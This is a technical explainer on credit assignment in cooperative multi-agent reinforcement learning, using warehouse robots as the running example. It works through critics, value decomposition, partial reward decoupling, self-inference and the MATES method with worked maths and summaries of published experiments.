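The shared estimate becomes a problem when the critic learns from its own predictions. Suppose agent 2 always reaches $o$ from an earlier observation that agent 1 never makes, and the step between them earns no reward. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the correct value of the earlier observation is $0.9 \times 4 = 3.6$. A one-step TD target would be $0.9 \times 7 = 6.3$, so agent 2 would learn to seek out a situation worth much less than the critic predicts. Recorded returns don't have this problem, which is an argument for a $\lambda$ close to 1. Memory also helps,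 because an agent that remembers the earlier observation can distinguish its case from agent 1's. On most maps, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues give both networks the last four observations.

### Four robots, one return

Parameter sharing gives the critic $N$ training examples per time step, but they are worth less than $N$ independent ones. If $N$ numbers each have variance $\sigma^2$ and each pair has correlation $\rho$, the variance of their mean is

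$$\frac{1}{N^2}\big(N\sigma^2 + N(N-1)\rho\sigma^2\big) = \frac{\sigma^2\,(1 + (N-1)\rho)}{N}.$$

The $N$ numbers are therefore equivalent to $N / (1 + (N-1)\rho)$ independent ones. With $\rho = 0.5$, four robots give the equivalent of 1.6 independent samples and 64 robots give 1.97, and the total stays below two however many robots are added.

For the critic's targets, the correlation can be much higher than 0.5. Two robots that make the same observation at the same step have exactly the same target, so $\rho = 1$ and the second robot adds nothing to the estimate for that observation. If they make it ten steps apart, their targets still include most of the same future rewards. When rewards at different steps are independent and equally variable, and the task goes on indefinitely, the correlation between returns $k$ steps apart is $\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $k = 10$, that's about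 0.90, and the two returns are equivalent to 1.05 independent samples. The additional robots do make the inputs more varied, because they visit parts of the floor that one robot would rarely reach.

Sharing parameters helps the policy update more than it helps the return estimate. Each robot contributes the team's return, minus the predicted return, multiplied by $\nabla \log \pi(a_i \mid o_i)$. The robots draw their actions independently, so if any one action barely affects the size of the return, their contributions are nearly uncorrelated even though they all contain the same return. Averaging the contributions therefore reduces the noise in the update.

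Running more simulated warehouses in parallel would supply independent returns. Yu and colleagues recommend large batches of experience for PPO. In nearly all their tests, final performance was poor below a critical batch size, while batches far above that size sometimes wasted data. They also found that reusing a batch too often hurts performance, and suggest at most ten passes over the data in difficult tasks.

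### From separate updates to the team's gradient

Each robot's update uses only its own observation and action, yet together the updates follow the gradient of the team's objective. Baxter and Bartlett (2001), in *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation*, show this for agents that have separate parameters $\theta^1, \dots, \theta^N$ and receive the same reward. Because the agents choose independently given their observations, the probability of a joint action is a product, and its logarithm is a sum:

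$$\log \boldsymbol{\pi}(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{o}) = \sum_i \log \pi_i(a_i \mid o_i; \theta^i).$$

Only one term contains $\theta^i$, so differentiating with respect to $\theta^i$ removes all the others. In Baxter and Bartlett's algorithm, which maximises the average reward per step, an agent keeps a discounted sum of its own past terms $\nabla \log \pi_i$, multiplies it by each new reward and averages the products. Running the algorithm once for the whole team, with all observations and actions joined into one vector, gives exactly the same gradient estimate as running it separately for each agent and concatenating the results. The agents need no communication apart from the common reward.

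When the agents share their weights, the pieces overlap and have to be added: $\nabla J(\theta)$ is the sum of the agents' separate gradients, evaluated at the common $\theta$. The charging bay, where the team earns 1 if exactly one of two robots leaves, makes a good test. If the robots leave with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the expected reward is

$$J = p_1(1 - p_2) + p_2(1 - p_1).$$

The separate derivatives are $1 - 2p_2$ for the first robot and $1 - 2p_1$ for the second. If both robots use the same $p$, the derivatives add up to $2(1 - 2p)$, which is the derivative of the shared objective $2p(1-p)$.

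The bay example also shows that following a correct gradient does not guarantee the best policy. With a shared $p$, learning stops at $p = \tfrac{1}{2}$, where the expected reward is one half. If separate robots start with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, their derivatives are $+0.2$ and $-0.2$, so the probabilities move apart until one robot always leaves and the other always waits. Both teams follow the gradient of the team's reward, but the shared network can only move both probabilities together.

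### Local and central critics

*Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) proves that A's policy receives the same update on average from a central critic as from a decentralised one, even though only the central critic's input would show whether B is two or ten steps from its delivery.

Let $Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})$ be the expected team return given all agents' histories and actions, and $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$ the expected team return given only those of agent $i$. The local value is the average of the central one over what agent $i$ can't see:

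$$Q_i(h_i, a_i) = \mathbb{E}\big[Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \mid h_i, a_i\big].$$

The policy gradient multiplies the value by $\nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$, which depends only on $h_i$ and $a_i$. One can therefore average over the teammates first and multiply afterwards, and

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})\, \nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[Q_i(h_i, a_i)\, \nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\big].$$

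In the earlier example, the central critic gives 1.62 in half the cases and 1.16 in the other half, while the local critic always gives the average, 1.39. A's policy can't respond to the difference, so only the average affects it.

The theorem needs several assumptions:

- All agents receive a common reward, and the data come from their current policies.
- Both critics have converged to the true values for those policies.
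- The critics read histories. The local critic has the same information as the policy it trains, and the central critic has everybody's histories.
- Agents remember a fixed number of past steps, and the distribution of these histories is stationary.
- All agents' policies have the same parameterisation.

An extended version, *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2024), weights histories by discounted visit counts and no longer needs the stationary distribution. It still assumes that the critics have converged, an assumption Lyu and colleagues call unrealistic.

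#### Where the critics differ

Under the same assumptions, a central critic's update has at least as much variance as a local critic's. The additional variance comes from how much $Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})$ varies for a given $h_i$ and $a_i$. In a guessing game from Lyu and colleagues, each of two agents sees a random bit and has to guess the other's. The team gets 10 if both are right, $-10$ if both are wrong and 0 otherwise. A local critic correctly gives every guess the value 0. A central critic, which sees both bits, gives the same guess a value of 10, $-10$ or 0 depending on the other agent's bit and guess, with a variance of 50. When the game also had a safe option with a reward of 5, agents with local critics reliably learned to take it, and agents with a central critic did so less reliably.

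This comparison assumes that the critic's value replaces the return in the update. PPO mainly uses the critic as a baseline to subtract from the recorded return, which can reverse the ranking. In the example with A and B, the recorded return is 1.62 or 1.16. Subtracting the local prediction of 1.39 leaves noise of 0.23 either way, and subtracting the central prediction leaves none. Yu and colleagues say the purpose of the value function is to reduce variance, and they let it read global information for that reason. So the variance theorem doesn't show that a central critic makes PPO noisier.

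The local critic has to average over teammates it can't observe, whose policies keep changing, so its targets are noisy and its estimates tend to lag behind those changes. A central critic has steadier targets, but its input grows with the number of agents, which makes it harder to train. Lyu and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off between bias in the values and variance in the policy updates, and in most of their tasks the two kinds of critic performed about equally well.

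The theorem doesn't cover a critic that uses the true state but not the agents' histories. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) credits MADDPG and COMA with making such critics popular, and calls removing partial observability from the critic "typically a bad idea". The 2024 paper by Lyu and colleagues illustrates why with a game in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors and two agents can listen for it before they open one. In the example, they listen twice and then open the more promising door. If both have heard the tiger on the left twice, opening the right-hand door brings an expected reward of 19.93. But the state contains only the tiger's position, and the state-based critic values listening at $-18.175$ wherever the tiger is and whatever the agents have heard, so they can't learn from it that information is worth gathering. Giving the critic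 both the state and the histories removes the bias.

#### A trap that both critics share

Equal expected gradients also mean that a central critic can't rescue agents from a bad local optimum. Lyu and colleagues use the Climb Game, a one-step game in which two agents each choose among three actions and receive a common reward:

| | Agent 1 plays $u_1$ | Agent 1 plays $u_2$ | Agent 1 plays $u_3$ |
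|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 plays $u_1$ | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 2 plays $u_2$ | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent 2 plays $u_3$ | 0 | 0 | 5 |

If both agents start by choosing at random, agent 1's average returns for $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ are $-19/3$, $-23/3$ and $11/3$, so it learns to prefer $u_3$, as does agent 2. Both then choose $u_1$ less often, and neither finds out that they would receive a return of 11 if both chose it. A central critic quickly learns that $(u_1, u_1)$ is worth 11, but agent 1's update still averages over agent 2's actual choices. In the experiments, teams with either kind of critic ended at $(u_3, u_3)$, while a single controller for both agents found the optimum.

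The joint action $(u_3, u_3)$ isn't an equilibrium of the game. Agent 2 could raise the reward from 5 to 6 by switching to $u_2$, and agent 1 could then raise it to 7 by switching to $u_2$ as well. The learners had presumably stopped exploring before they found these better joint actions.

### Fitting the sum of the outputs

Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, fit the predictions jointly. In a value decomposition network (VDN), agent $i$ computes a number $\tilde{Q}_i(h_i, a_i)$ from its own history and action, and only the sum has to match the team return:

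$$Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde{Q}_i(h_i, a_i).$$

Training uses Q-learning with the common reward. The trainer adds up the outputs, computes one TD error for the total,

$$\delta = r + \gamma \sum_i \max_{b_i} \tilde{Q}_i(h_i', b_i) - \sum_i \tilde{Q}_i(h_i, a_i),$$

and passes it back through the sum to every agent's network. The networks may share their weights, in which case one network supplies all the terms.

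In statistical terms, independent PPO runs $N$ separate regressions with the same target, and VDN runs one regression with $N$ groups of inputs. A robot in an empty corner has to predict the whole team return in independent PPO, but in VDN it only has to predict what the other robots' terms leave unexplained, which may be nothing. In the example of A and B, if A's term is 0.81 and B's is 0.81 or 0.35, depending on B's distance, the sum is 1.62 or 1.16. This is the correct team return in both cases, because B's term supplies the information about B that A lacks.

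A still can't compute this sum when it acts alone, but it doesn't need to. For any joint action $\mathbf{b}$,

$$\sum_i \tilde{Q}_i(h_i, b_i) \le \sum_i \max_{b_i'} \tilde{Q}_i(h_i, b_i'),$$

with equality if every agent picks an action that maximises its own term. The agents' separate choices therefore maximise the total. Four robots with five actions each compare 20 numbers in all, whereas a central controller would have to search $5^4 = 625$ joint actions. So a robot can choose well for the team without being able to say what the team's return will be.

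During training, however, a central trainer must add up the terms at every step, or the agents must do so themselves by exchanging messages. The individual terms also have no fixed meaning. If the networks are separate, adding 10 to one agent's outputs and subtracting 10 from another's changes neither the total nor any agent's choices. Sunehag and colleagues therefore don't require a term to be the expected return for any particular reward.

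#### When a sum is enough

Sunehag and colleagues motivate the sum with the case where the team's reward is itself a sum, $r = r_1(o_1, a_1) + r_2(o_2, a_2)$. The team's value then splits exactly into one value for each part of the reward. These values may still depend on everyone's observations and actions, so replacing them with local terms is an approximation. The approximation works well if each agent's future depends mainly on its own situation. In the warehouse, the team's reward is such a sum, and the approximation is good until the robots get in one another's way.

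In general, a sum can represent the returns of two agents only if, for any actions $a, a'$ of the first and $b, b'$ of the second,

$$Q(a,b) + Q(a',b') = Q(a,b') + Q(a',b).$$

Both sides contain the same four terms, so they must be equal. The charging bay doesn't satisfy this equation. The team gets 0 if both robots leave or both wait, and 1 in each of the two cases where exactly one leaves, so the equation would require $0 = 2$. If both robots explore at random, the best-fitting sum gives every joint action a value of one half, and the robots learn nothing about which of them should leave.

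A poor fit isn't always harmful. Lyu and colleagues describe another one-step game, in which two agents make breakfast. The reward is 3 for cereal with milk, 1 for pickles with vodka, and 0 for the other two combinations. With random exploration, the best-fitting sum gives these four combinations values of 2, 0, 1 and 1, respectively. Every value is off by 1, but cereal with milk still has the highest value. In the Climb Game, by contrast, the best-fitting sum is about $-9.2$ for $(u_1, u_1)$, whose reward is 11, and about 8.8 for $(u_3, u_3)$, whose reward is 5. VDN would initially move towards the same trap as the two kinds of critic.

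### Credit for a shared reward

A common reward measures how well the team did, but a robot can't tell from it whether its own actions contributed. If robot A waits while B, C and D deliver, the reward makes waiting look like a good action. Sunehag and colleagues call such rewards spurious. In independent PPO, the TD error includes these rewards in full, because a local critic can't predict deliveries outside its view and so can't subtract the rewards for them.

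Suppose each robot's deliveries contribute the same independent variance to the team return, and A wants to know which of two moves is better. As more robots join, the effect of A's move stays the same size but the variance of the return grows in proportion to $N$, so A needs about 16 times as many trials with 64 robots as with four. Parameter sharing can roughly make up for this, because 64 robots also supply 16 times as many trials per time step, and their random choices are independent. This depends on the robots facing comparable situations, and a robot that learns alone doesn't get the benefit.

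An agent can also learn to do nothing when credit is assigned poorly. Sunehag and colleagues describe a football team of two learners in which one becomes the better scorer. When the weaker player shoots, the team does worse on average than when it leaves the shot to its teammate, so it learns not to shoot and never improves. They observed these "lazy agents" when one central learner controlled both agents, and in VDN with separate networks on a hard version of the Fetch task, in which two agents carry objects back through a single corridor. This is less likely with shared weights because whatever the active agent learns is immediately available to the other.

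Fetch also provides the best evidence that VDN can assign credit. The team earned 3 points for each pick-up and 5 for each drop-off, and the reward signal didn't indicate which agent had earned them. In a trained network with shared weights, each agent's term generally rose before that agent's own pick-ups and drop-offs and not before its teammate's. The regression could separate the agents' contributions because an agent's own observations predict its own successes best. Sharing weights was a handicap in another task, Checkers, where one player's rewards were ten times as large as the other's, so one network had to produce outputs on two very different scales.

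A more direct remedy is to ask what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Difference rewards, which Sunehag and colleagues discuss as an alternative to VDN, measure the effect of one agent's action on the whole system's reward. COMA does something similar with a central critic, taking the value of the joint action and subtracting the average over the agent's possible actions, with the teammates' actions held fixed. In the breakfast game, if agent 2 has chosen milk and agent 1 picks at random, cereal scores $3 - 1.5 = 1.5$ and pickles score $-1.5$. If agent 2 has chosen vodka, cereal scores $-0.5$ and pickles score $0.5$. Agent 1 no longer gets credit for what agent 2 contributed. But a local critic can't compute these scores, because it doesn't know the teammates' actions and can't evaluate combinations nobody tried.

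## What is missing when each agent sees only its own reward

A robot rewarded only for its own deliveries no longer gets credit for its teammates' work, but it also gets no credit for stepping aside so that a teammate can deliver. Parameter sharing alone does not solve this problem. If identical agents follow one policy and start from a symmetric distribution, each expects $1/N$ of the team's summed return, so a policy that is better for one agent is better for the team. The usual training update can still make the shared policy worse for every agent, because it includes only the effect of an agent's action on that agent's own return.

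### When every agent's own reward points the wrong way

Suppose two agents each decide whether to contribute to a common project. A contribution costs the contributor 3 and gives each of the two agents 2. If both contribute, each earns $4 - 3 = 1$. If only one does, the contributor loses 1 and the other agent earns 2. If neither does, both earn 0. With contribution probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the expected returns are

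$$J_1 = 2(p_1 + p_2) - 3p_1 = 2p_2 - p_1, \qquad J_2 = 2p_1 - p_2, \qquad J_1 + J_2 = p_1 + p_2.$$

Agent 1 controls only $p_1$. The derivative of its own expected return with respect to $p_1$ is $-1$, while the derivative of the team return is $+1$. So agent 1 learns to hold back, as does agent 2, and the team earns 0 instead of 2. (This is a prisoner's dilemma.)

If both agents use the same network, with a single probability $p$, each agent's expected return is $2p - p = p$. This is half of the team's expected return, $2p$, and both rise with $p$. But in ordinary policy-gradient training with shared weights, each agent computes a correction from its own action and its own return, and the trainer adds the corrections. Each correction is $-1$, so the update is $-2$, although the derivative of the team return is $+2$.

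A better critic wouldn't help. At $p = \tfrac{1}{2}$, a perfect local critic predicts a return of 0.5, and doubling this gives the correct team return of 1. But an agent earns 0 on average when it contributes and 1 when it holds back, so contributing has an advantage of $-0.5$. The agents therefore learn to contribute less, which lowers the team return even though they can estimate it perfectly.

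The following table shows how much each agent's contribution changes each agent's return.

| | Change in agent 1's return | Change in agent 2's return |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 contributes | −1 | +2 |
| Agent 2 contributes | +2 | −1 |

The four entries add up to $+2$, the correct derivative. The usual update adds up only the two entries of $-1$.

### The omitted effects and the corrected gradient

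The same thing happens in general. Let $A_j(s, \mathbf{a}) = Q_j(s, \mathbf{a}) - V_j(s)$ be the advantage of the joint action for agent $j$'s own return. For agents that share the weights $\theta$, the gradient of the summed return is

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid o_i) \sum_{j=1}^{N} A_j(s, \mathbf{a})\Big],$$

whereas the usual shared update follows

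$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid o_i)\, A_i(s, \mathbf{a})\Big].$$

The usual update leaves out every term with $i \neq j$ (12 of 16 terms for four robots), and so omits the effects of an agent's action on its teammates' rewards. Weighting each action by the sum of all agents' returns corrects this, and is equivalent to giving every agent the sum of all rewards as a common reward.

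These terms are easy to omit, as one of Chu and Ye's methods shows. Its central critic has a separate output for each agent's return, and every output depends on all the agents' actions. But the policy update adjusts each agent's action using only that agent's output. Summing the outputs first would have included each action's effects on the other agents' returns, with almost no extra computation.

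*CM3* (Yang, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2018) derives the double sum for agents that have different goals but want the whole team to succeed. For example, drivers who each take the route that would be best on an empty road can do badly together. To measure one agent's effect on another, Yang and colleagues train a "credit function", which predicts agent $n$'s return from the state and the action of a single agent $m$. In the contribution game with $p = \tfrac{1}{2}$, the credit function for agent 1's return is 1.5 if agent 2 contributes and $-0.5$ if it doesn't. The difference is the $+2$ in the table.

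Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write the same gradient in a different order. Each agent's advantage multiplies the terms of all the agents' actions:

$$g_i = \mathbb{E}\Big[A_i(s, \mathbf{a}) \sum_{j=1}^{N} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_j \mid \mathbf{o})\Big].$$

The policies take the joint observation $\mathbf{o}$ because the agents communicate. The sum of the $g_i$ is the gradient of the team return. The proof swaps the two sums and then, like Baxter and Bartlett's, adds up the agents' log-probabilities. Blumenkamp and Prorok conclude that training converges to a local maximum of the summed return if the critic has a suitable form and the updates are slow enough.

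When the agents are identical, each agent's expected return is $1/N$ of the team's for every value of $\theta$, so each $g_i$ is $1/N$ of the team's gradient. In the table, $g_i$ corresponds to the sum of one column, $-1 + 2 = +1$. An agent can therefore find the right direction from its own reward alone if it also uses that reward to reinforce its teammates' actions. To do this, it has to know what its teammates observed and did. It already has their policies, because it has a copy of the shared network. The estimate is noisier than one that uses every agent's reward.

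Blumenkamp and Prorok tested what happens when one agent ignores the others' rewards, though they didn't compare their gradient with the usual update. In a path-planning task with 16 agents, the cooperative team earned 29.1 per agent. They froze the team's policy and retrained one agent to maximise only its own return. That agent reached 37.7 while the others fell to 8.9, so the team average dropped to about 10.7. When the selfish agent couldn't send messages, the average was about 27.4. Most of the drop therefore came from misleading messages rather than from the agent getting in its teammates' way.

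The omitted terms vanish if no agent's action affects a teammate's return. Designers can also choose rewards that penalise an agent for some of the harm it causes, for example by penalising both robots in a collision, but this may not be enough. Suppose a shortcut adds 0.3 to a robot's return but leads to a collision one time in five, and a collision subtracts 1 from the return of each of the two robots. The robot's own expected gain is $0.3 - 0.2 = 0.1$, so it learns to take the shortcut, but the team's expected gain is $0.3 - 0.4 = -0.1$.

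### Keeping only the teammates an agent affects

Summing all the agents' rewards brings back the noise of a common reward. Suppose robots A and B want to enter the same cell, and only each robot's next delivery counts, with $\gamma = 0.9$. If A goes first, A delivers after two steps and B after five. If A yields, B delivers after two steps and A after three. Yielding lowers A's return by $0.81 - 0.729 = 0.081$ and raises B's by $0.81 - 0.59 = 0.22$, so the team gains about 0.14. Robots C and D are far away, and A's choice doesn't affect them. If the four returns vary independently and by the same amount, leaving out C and D halves the variance of the sum.

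Freed, Kapoor and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Cooperative Multi-Agent Policies with Partial Reward Decoupling*, turn this into a general method. They define agent $i$'s relevant set $R_i$ as the agents whose expected future rewards depend on $i$'s current action, and replace the sum over all agents by a sum over this set:

$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid s) \sum_{j \in R_i} \big(Q_j(s, \mathbf{a}) - b_{ij}\big)\Big].$$

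Here $b_{ij}$ is a baseline that doesn't depend on agent $i$'s action. Dropping the other agents introduces no bias. If $Q_j$ doesn't depend on $a_i$, it is a constant factor when we average over agent $i$'s actions, and

$$\sum_{a} \pi_i(a \mid s)\, \nabla \log \pi_i(a \mid s) = \nabla \sum_{a} \pi_i(a \mid s) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

The set of agents whose rewards are relevant to a given agent's update can change at every time step, and relevance needn't be mutual. In one of Freed and colleagues' examples, a robot puts wheels on a conveyor belt, another puts car bodies on it, and a third assembles the cars. The wheel robot affects the assembler's reward but not the body robot's, so its update should include the assembler's reward and leave out the body robot's.

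In practice, the agents have to learn who affects whom. Freed and colleagues train a central critic with an attention mechanism, which weights each agent's data by how much it should influence a prediction. If the critic gives agent $i$ a weight below a threshold when it predicts agent $j$'s return, the trainer drops $j$'s rewards from $i$'s update. The threshold rises from zero to 0.01 over 15,000 episodes, which gives the critic time to learn before the trainer drops anything.

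Freed and colleagues compared partial reward decoupling with actor-critic training on each agent's own reward and on the sum of all rewards. In one task, 30 agents travelled to their goals in pairs, and each earned rewards only for its partner's progress. An agent's own reward didn't depend on its actions, so agents that trained on it made no significant progress. Partial reward decoupling learned faster than training on the sum and reached a higher reward. Late in training, its gradient estimates had less than a tenth of the variance of those that used the sum. COMA learned faster than partial reward decoupling but was unstable.

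Another task was a social dilemma with two teams, each with its own goal region. An agent earned rewards in either region, but entering the other team's region penalised every member of that team. The other team's region was closer about half the time, and agents that trained on their own rewards learned a severely suboptimal strategy. In a collision-avoidance task, training on own rewards was fastest at first when collisions penalised the agents involved, but performance later collapsed. It led to a suboptimal policy when collisions penalised everyone except the agents involved.

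Kapoor, Freed and colleagues (2024), in *Assigning Credit with Partial Reward Decoupling in Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization*, apply the idea to MAPPO, a version of PPO with a central critic. They argue that the variance of an agent's update grows with the size of the team, and say that their upper bound on it grows roughly linearly. If each agent's advantage estimate has variance $\sigma^2$, however, the bound is

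$$N\sigma^2 + N(N-1)\sigma^2 = N^2\sigma^2,$$

which grows quadratically. Linear growth is what one gets if the estimates are uncorrelated. Either way, dropping irrelevant agents helps more in large teams.

The 2024 version also needs less computation, because a separate value network directly predicts the summed return of an agent's relevant set. With 24 agents, each update takes 24 critic evaluations instead of 576. In tests on seven tasks, including three StarCraft battles, only the variants of partial reward decoupling did consistently well. The best was usually a "soft" variant, which multiplies each teammate's reward by its attention weight instead of applying a threshold. It lost in only one task, to QMIX, a relative of VDN that combines the agents' values more flexibly than a sum does. In a task where 24 agents in three teams had to avoid collisions with their own teammates, the critic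 correctly gave agents on other teams weights close to zero.

Soft weights are riskier than they look because they can shrink a reward that matters. In the contribution game, if agent 1 gives agent 2's reward a weight of $w$, its derivative becomes $-1 + 2w$. This is positive only if $w > \tfrac{1}{2}$, so with a smaller weight agent 1 still learns to withhold its contribution.

Kapoor and colleagues also extend the method to common rewards by dividing the team return among the agents in proportion to the attention their actions receive. They call this a heuristic. Attention measures influence, whether good or bad, so an agent that keeps blocking the others could receive a large share of the return.

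Partial reward decoupling can't help much if every agent affects every other, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge. In a warehouse that runs all day, a robot's move today could slightly affect almost any later delivery, so the exact relevant set might include the whole team, and a threshold would give only an approximation. Training also requires every agent's rewards and a critic that reads every agent's states and actions. In the 2021 experiments, even the policies read all the agents' observations. The method therefore reduces the noise in the team's rewards but gives an agent no way to find out rewards it doesn't receive.

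### Running one's own network on a teammate's observation

Could an agent work out the missing rewards by itself? Identical agents have the same value function from their own points of view, so robot A can feed B's observation into A's own critic to estimate B's return. To judge whether its latest action helped B, A could use B's TD error,

$$\delta_B = r_B + \gamma V(o_B') - V(o_B).$$

The critic provides both values but not the reward $r_B$. If the reward depends only on what an agent observes and does, A can learn the reward function from its own experience and apply it to B. In the contribution game, agent 1 earns $2a_2 - a_1$, where $a_i$ is 1 if agent $i$ contributes and 0 otherwise. By symmetry, agent 2 earns $2a_1 - a_2$, so the team's reward is $a_1 + a_2$. Agent 1 can calculate this without receiving agent 2's reward, as long as it sees both actions.

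In the warehouse, A would need B's action and B's observations before and after that action. Even when B is in the next cell, A can't see B's destination or everything around B. A has to guess this information unless B sends it in a message.

*Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Denton and colleagues, 2018) shows how such guessing can work. Each of two agents has a goal that the other doesn't know. After seeing the other agent's move, an agent runs its own policy network from the other's position and searches for the goal that would make this move most likely. In the warehouse, A would see B turn left and look for the destination that would make A most likely to turn left from B's position.

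One test was a game on an 8 × 8 grid with coins in three colours. Each of the two agents had its own colour, and both received the same reward, which was high if they collected coins in their two colours and avoided the third. Agents that inferred the other's colour earned more than agents that didn't model the other or that trained a separate network to predict its actions. But the agents could see the whole grid and each other's moves, so they only had to infer one colour out of three.

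#### Self-inference

Lin and Ling, in *Self-Inference of Others' Policies for Homogeneous Agents in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from the 2021 signal-processing conference ICASSP, use the same idea to predict teammates' actions. They start from MADDPG, in which each agent has a policy that acts on its own observation and a central critic that reads all observations and actions. To compute its TD target, agent $i$'s critic needs to know what the others would do next. MADDPG normally asks their actual policies. In a variant with policy inference, each agent trains a separate model of every teammate. With self-inference, agent $i$ uses its own policy $\mu_i$ for all of them:

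$$y_i = r_i + \gamma\, Q_i\big(\mathbf{o}', \mu_i(o_1'), \dots, \mu_i(o_N')\big).$$

This saves a lot of networks. An agent needs a policy and a critic, plus a slowly updated copy of each for computing targets, which makes four networks per agent and $4N$ in total. Separate models of the $N-1$ teammates, also with copies, add $2(N-1)$ networks per agent, and the total becomes

$$N\big(4 + 2(N-1)\big) = 2N(N+1).$$

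With six agents, that is 84 networks instead of 24. If the agents actually shared their weights, four networks would be enough for a team of any size.

Lin and Ling say that self-inference "guarantees the quality of agent modeling". That holds only if the agents' policies are alike, and in their method the agents have separate weights. To keep the policies similar, Lin and Ling add a term to each agent's loss that is meant to make the agent imitate its teammates' recorded actions. (In the poster version, this term has the wrong sign and would discourage imitation, presumably a misprint.) If the agents shared weights, self-inference would be exact and the imitation term unnecessary.

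Lin and Ling tested the method on a navigation task in which three to six agents have to occupy the same number of landmarks without colliding. Over five runs of 60,000 episodes, self-inference did about as well as MADDPG and the variant with separate models, and sometimes better. But all agents received the same reward, so none of them lacked information about their teammates' rewards.

With individual rewards, self-inference wouldn't correct the update, because the target contains only $r_i$ and the policy update changes only agent $i$'s own action in $Q_i$. In the contribution game, agent 1's critic would learn $2a_2 - a_1$, whose derivative with respect to $a_1$ is $-1$ however well the agent predicts $a_2$. Self-inference also requires each critic to take all the agents' observations and actions as input during training, which is a lot of information.

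#### Surrogate policies

*Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents* (Bolliger, Zauter and Ziegler, 2025) removes the teammates' observations. Each agent stores its own observations and rewards, and the actions all the agents took. Its policy network takes only its own observation as input but outputs an action for every member of the team. The agent carries out its own action and uses the other outputs, the "surrogate policies", to fill in its teammates' next actions in the TD target. Each agent must therefore be able to observe all its teammates' actions.

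Agent $i$ adjusts the whole joint action to maximise its own critic, so its surrogate policies choose whatever teammate actions are best for agent $i$ instead of imitating the teammates. Suppose each agent in the contribution game can contribute any amount between 0 and 1. Agent 1's network would then output a contribution of 0 for agent 1 and 1 for agent 2, which would earn agent 1 a reward of 2. Agent 2's network would output the reverse, so both agents would contribute nothing and earn 0.

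A common reward removes this conflict of interest, but the agents' plans can still clash. In the charging bay, each robot might plan to leave while the other waits, so neither gets out. Bolliger and colleagues acknowledge that agents may settle on contradictory joint plans, and suggest that neighbours exchange critic weights as a compromise.

Bolliger and colleagues tested surrogate policies in the same kind of landmark task as Lin and Ling, again with a common reward. MADDPG reached a better final score with two and three agents. With four and five, the scores were about equal and MADDPG learned more slowly, and with ten MADDPG was unstable. But when they looked at what the agents did, they found effective policies only with two or three agents, so both methods had failed with four and five, where their scores were about equal. The task also favoured surrogate policies because every agent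 could see the positions of all landmarks and all other agents.

### Own rewards and local critics in MATES

MATES, Abboud and Gal's method, needs much less information because its shared policy and critic use only local inputs. Each agent observes only its own task, such as the direction of its goal, and some local information about its neighbours.

Abboud and Gal first train a policy and a critic for a single agent alone in the environment. They then freeze both networks and put a small trainable network, the adapter, in front of each. The policy's adapter turns the agent's full observation into one that the single-agent policy can use. It might make a robot in the way look like an obstacle, so that the frozen policy steers around it. The critic's adapter does the same for the value prediction.

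MATES's stated objective is the sum of all agents' rewards, but each agent's critic learns from that agent's own reward from the environment. MATES keeps the standard update of its underlying algorithm, either independent PPO or independent soft actor-critic. The update therefore omits an agent's effects on its teammates' rewards and doesn't in general follow the gradient of the stated objective.

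How much it matters that each agent sees only its own reward depends on what that reward includes. Two of the three tasks come from VMAS, a simulator for teams of robots. *BenchMARL* (2023), which describes the software library Abboud and Gal used for training, says that VMAS tasks have a mixture of shared, independent and global rewards. An agent's own reward in these two tasks may therefore already include reward that the whole team earns.

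The table shows the three tasks, along with how many weights MATES trained in the second phase when it used independent PPO.

| Task | Agents in training | Measure of success | Trained weights, as a share of the full network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathfinding on a grid, with a new goal after each arrival | 64 | Goals reached per step | 8,931 (7.3%) |
| Navigation to assigned goals without collisions | 8 | Steps until all agents are at their goals | 5,029 (3.5%) |
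| Discovery of targets that reappear elsewhere | 8 | Targets covered per episode | 8,383 (5.6%) |

The percentages don't include the single-agent phase, in which the whole network has to learn.

In their abstract, Abboud and Gal say that MATES consistently outperformed training from scratch. They are more cautious in discussing the results, where they call MATES competitive with training from scratch and with fine-tuning the whole network, and say that no baseline was best throughout. MATES also worked with team sizes it hadn't trained on, where it often matched or beat fully trained policies.

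The single-agent policy could complete all three tasks without adaptation, even though it ignored the other agents, but it fell further behind MATES as the team grew. An adapter in front of a frozen network with random weights did much worse, so the skills from the single-agent phase mattered. These results suggest that an agent can complete much of these tasks by pursuing its own goal, and that reacting to neighbours becomes more important as agents have less space.

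Abboud and Gal's comparisons don't show how much the team loses because its agents ignore one another's rewards. They used the same per-agent rewards for all the reinforcement-learning methods, so any such loss would affect all of them. An agent can learn to avoid a neighbour because a collision would delay its own arrival, but it has no comparable reason to wait for a neighbour with a longer way to go. One could measure the loss by training MATES again with the sum of nearby agents' rewards.

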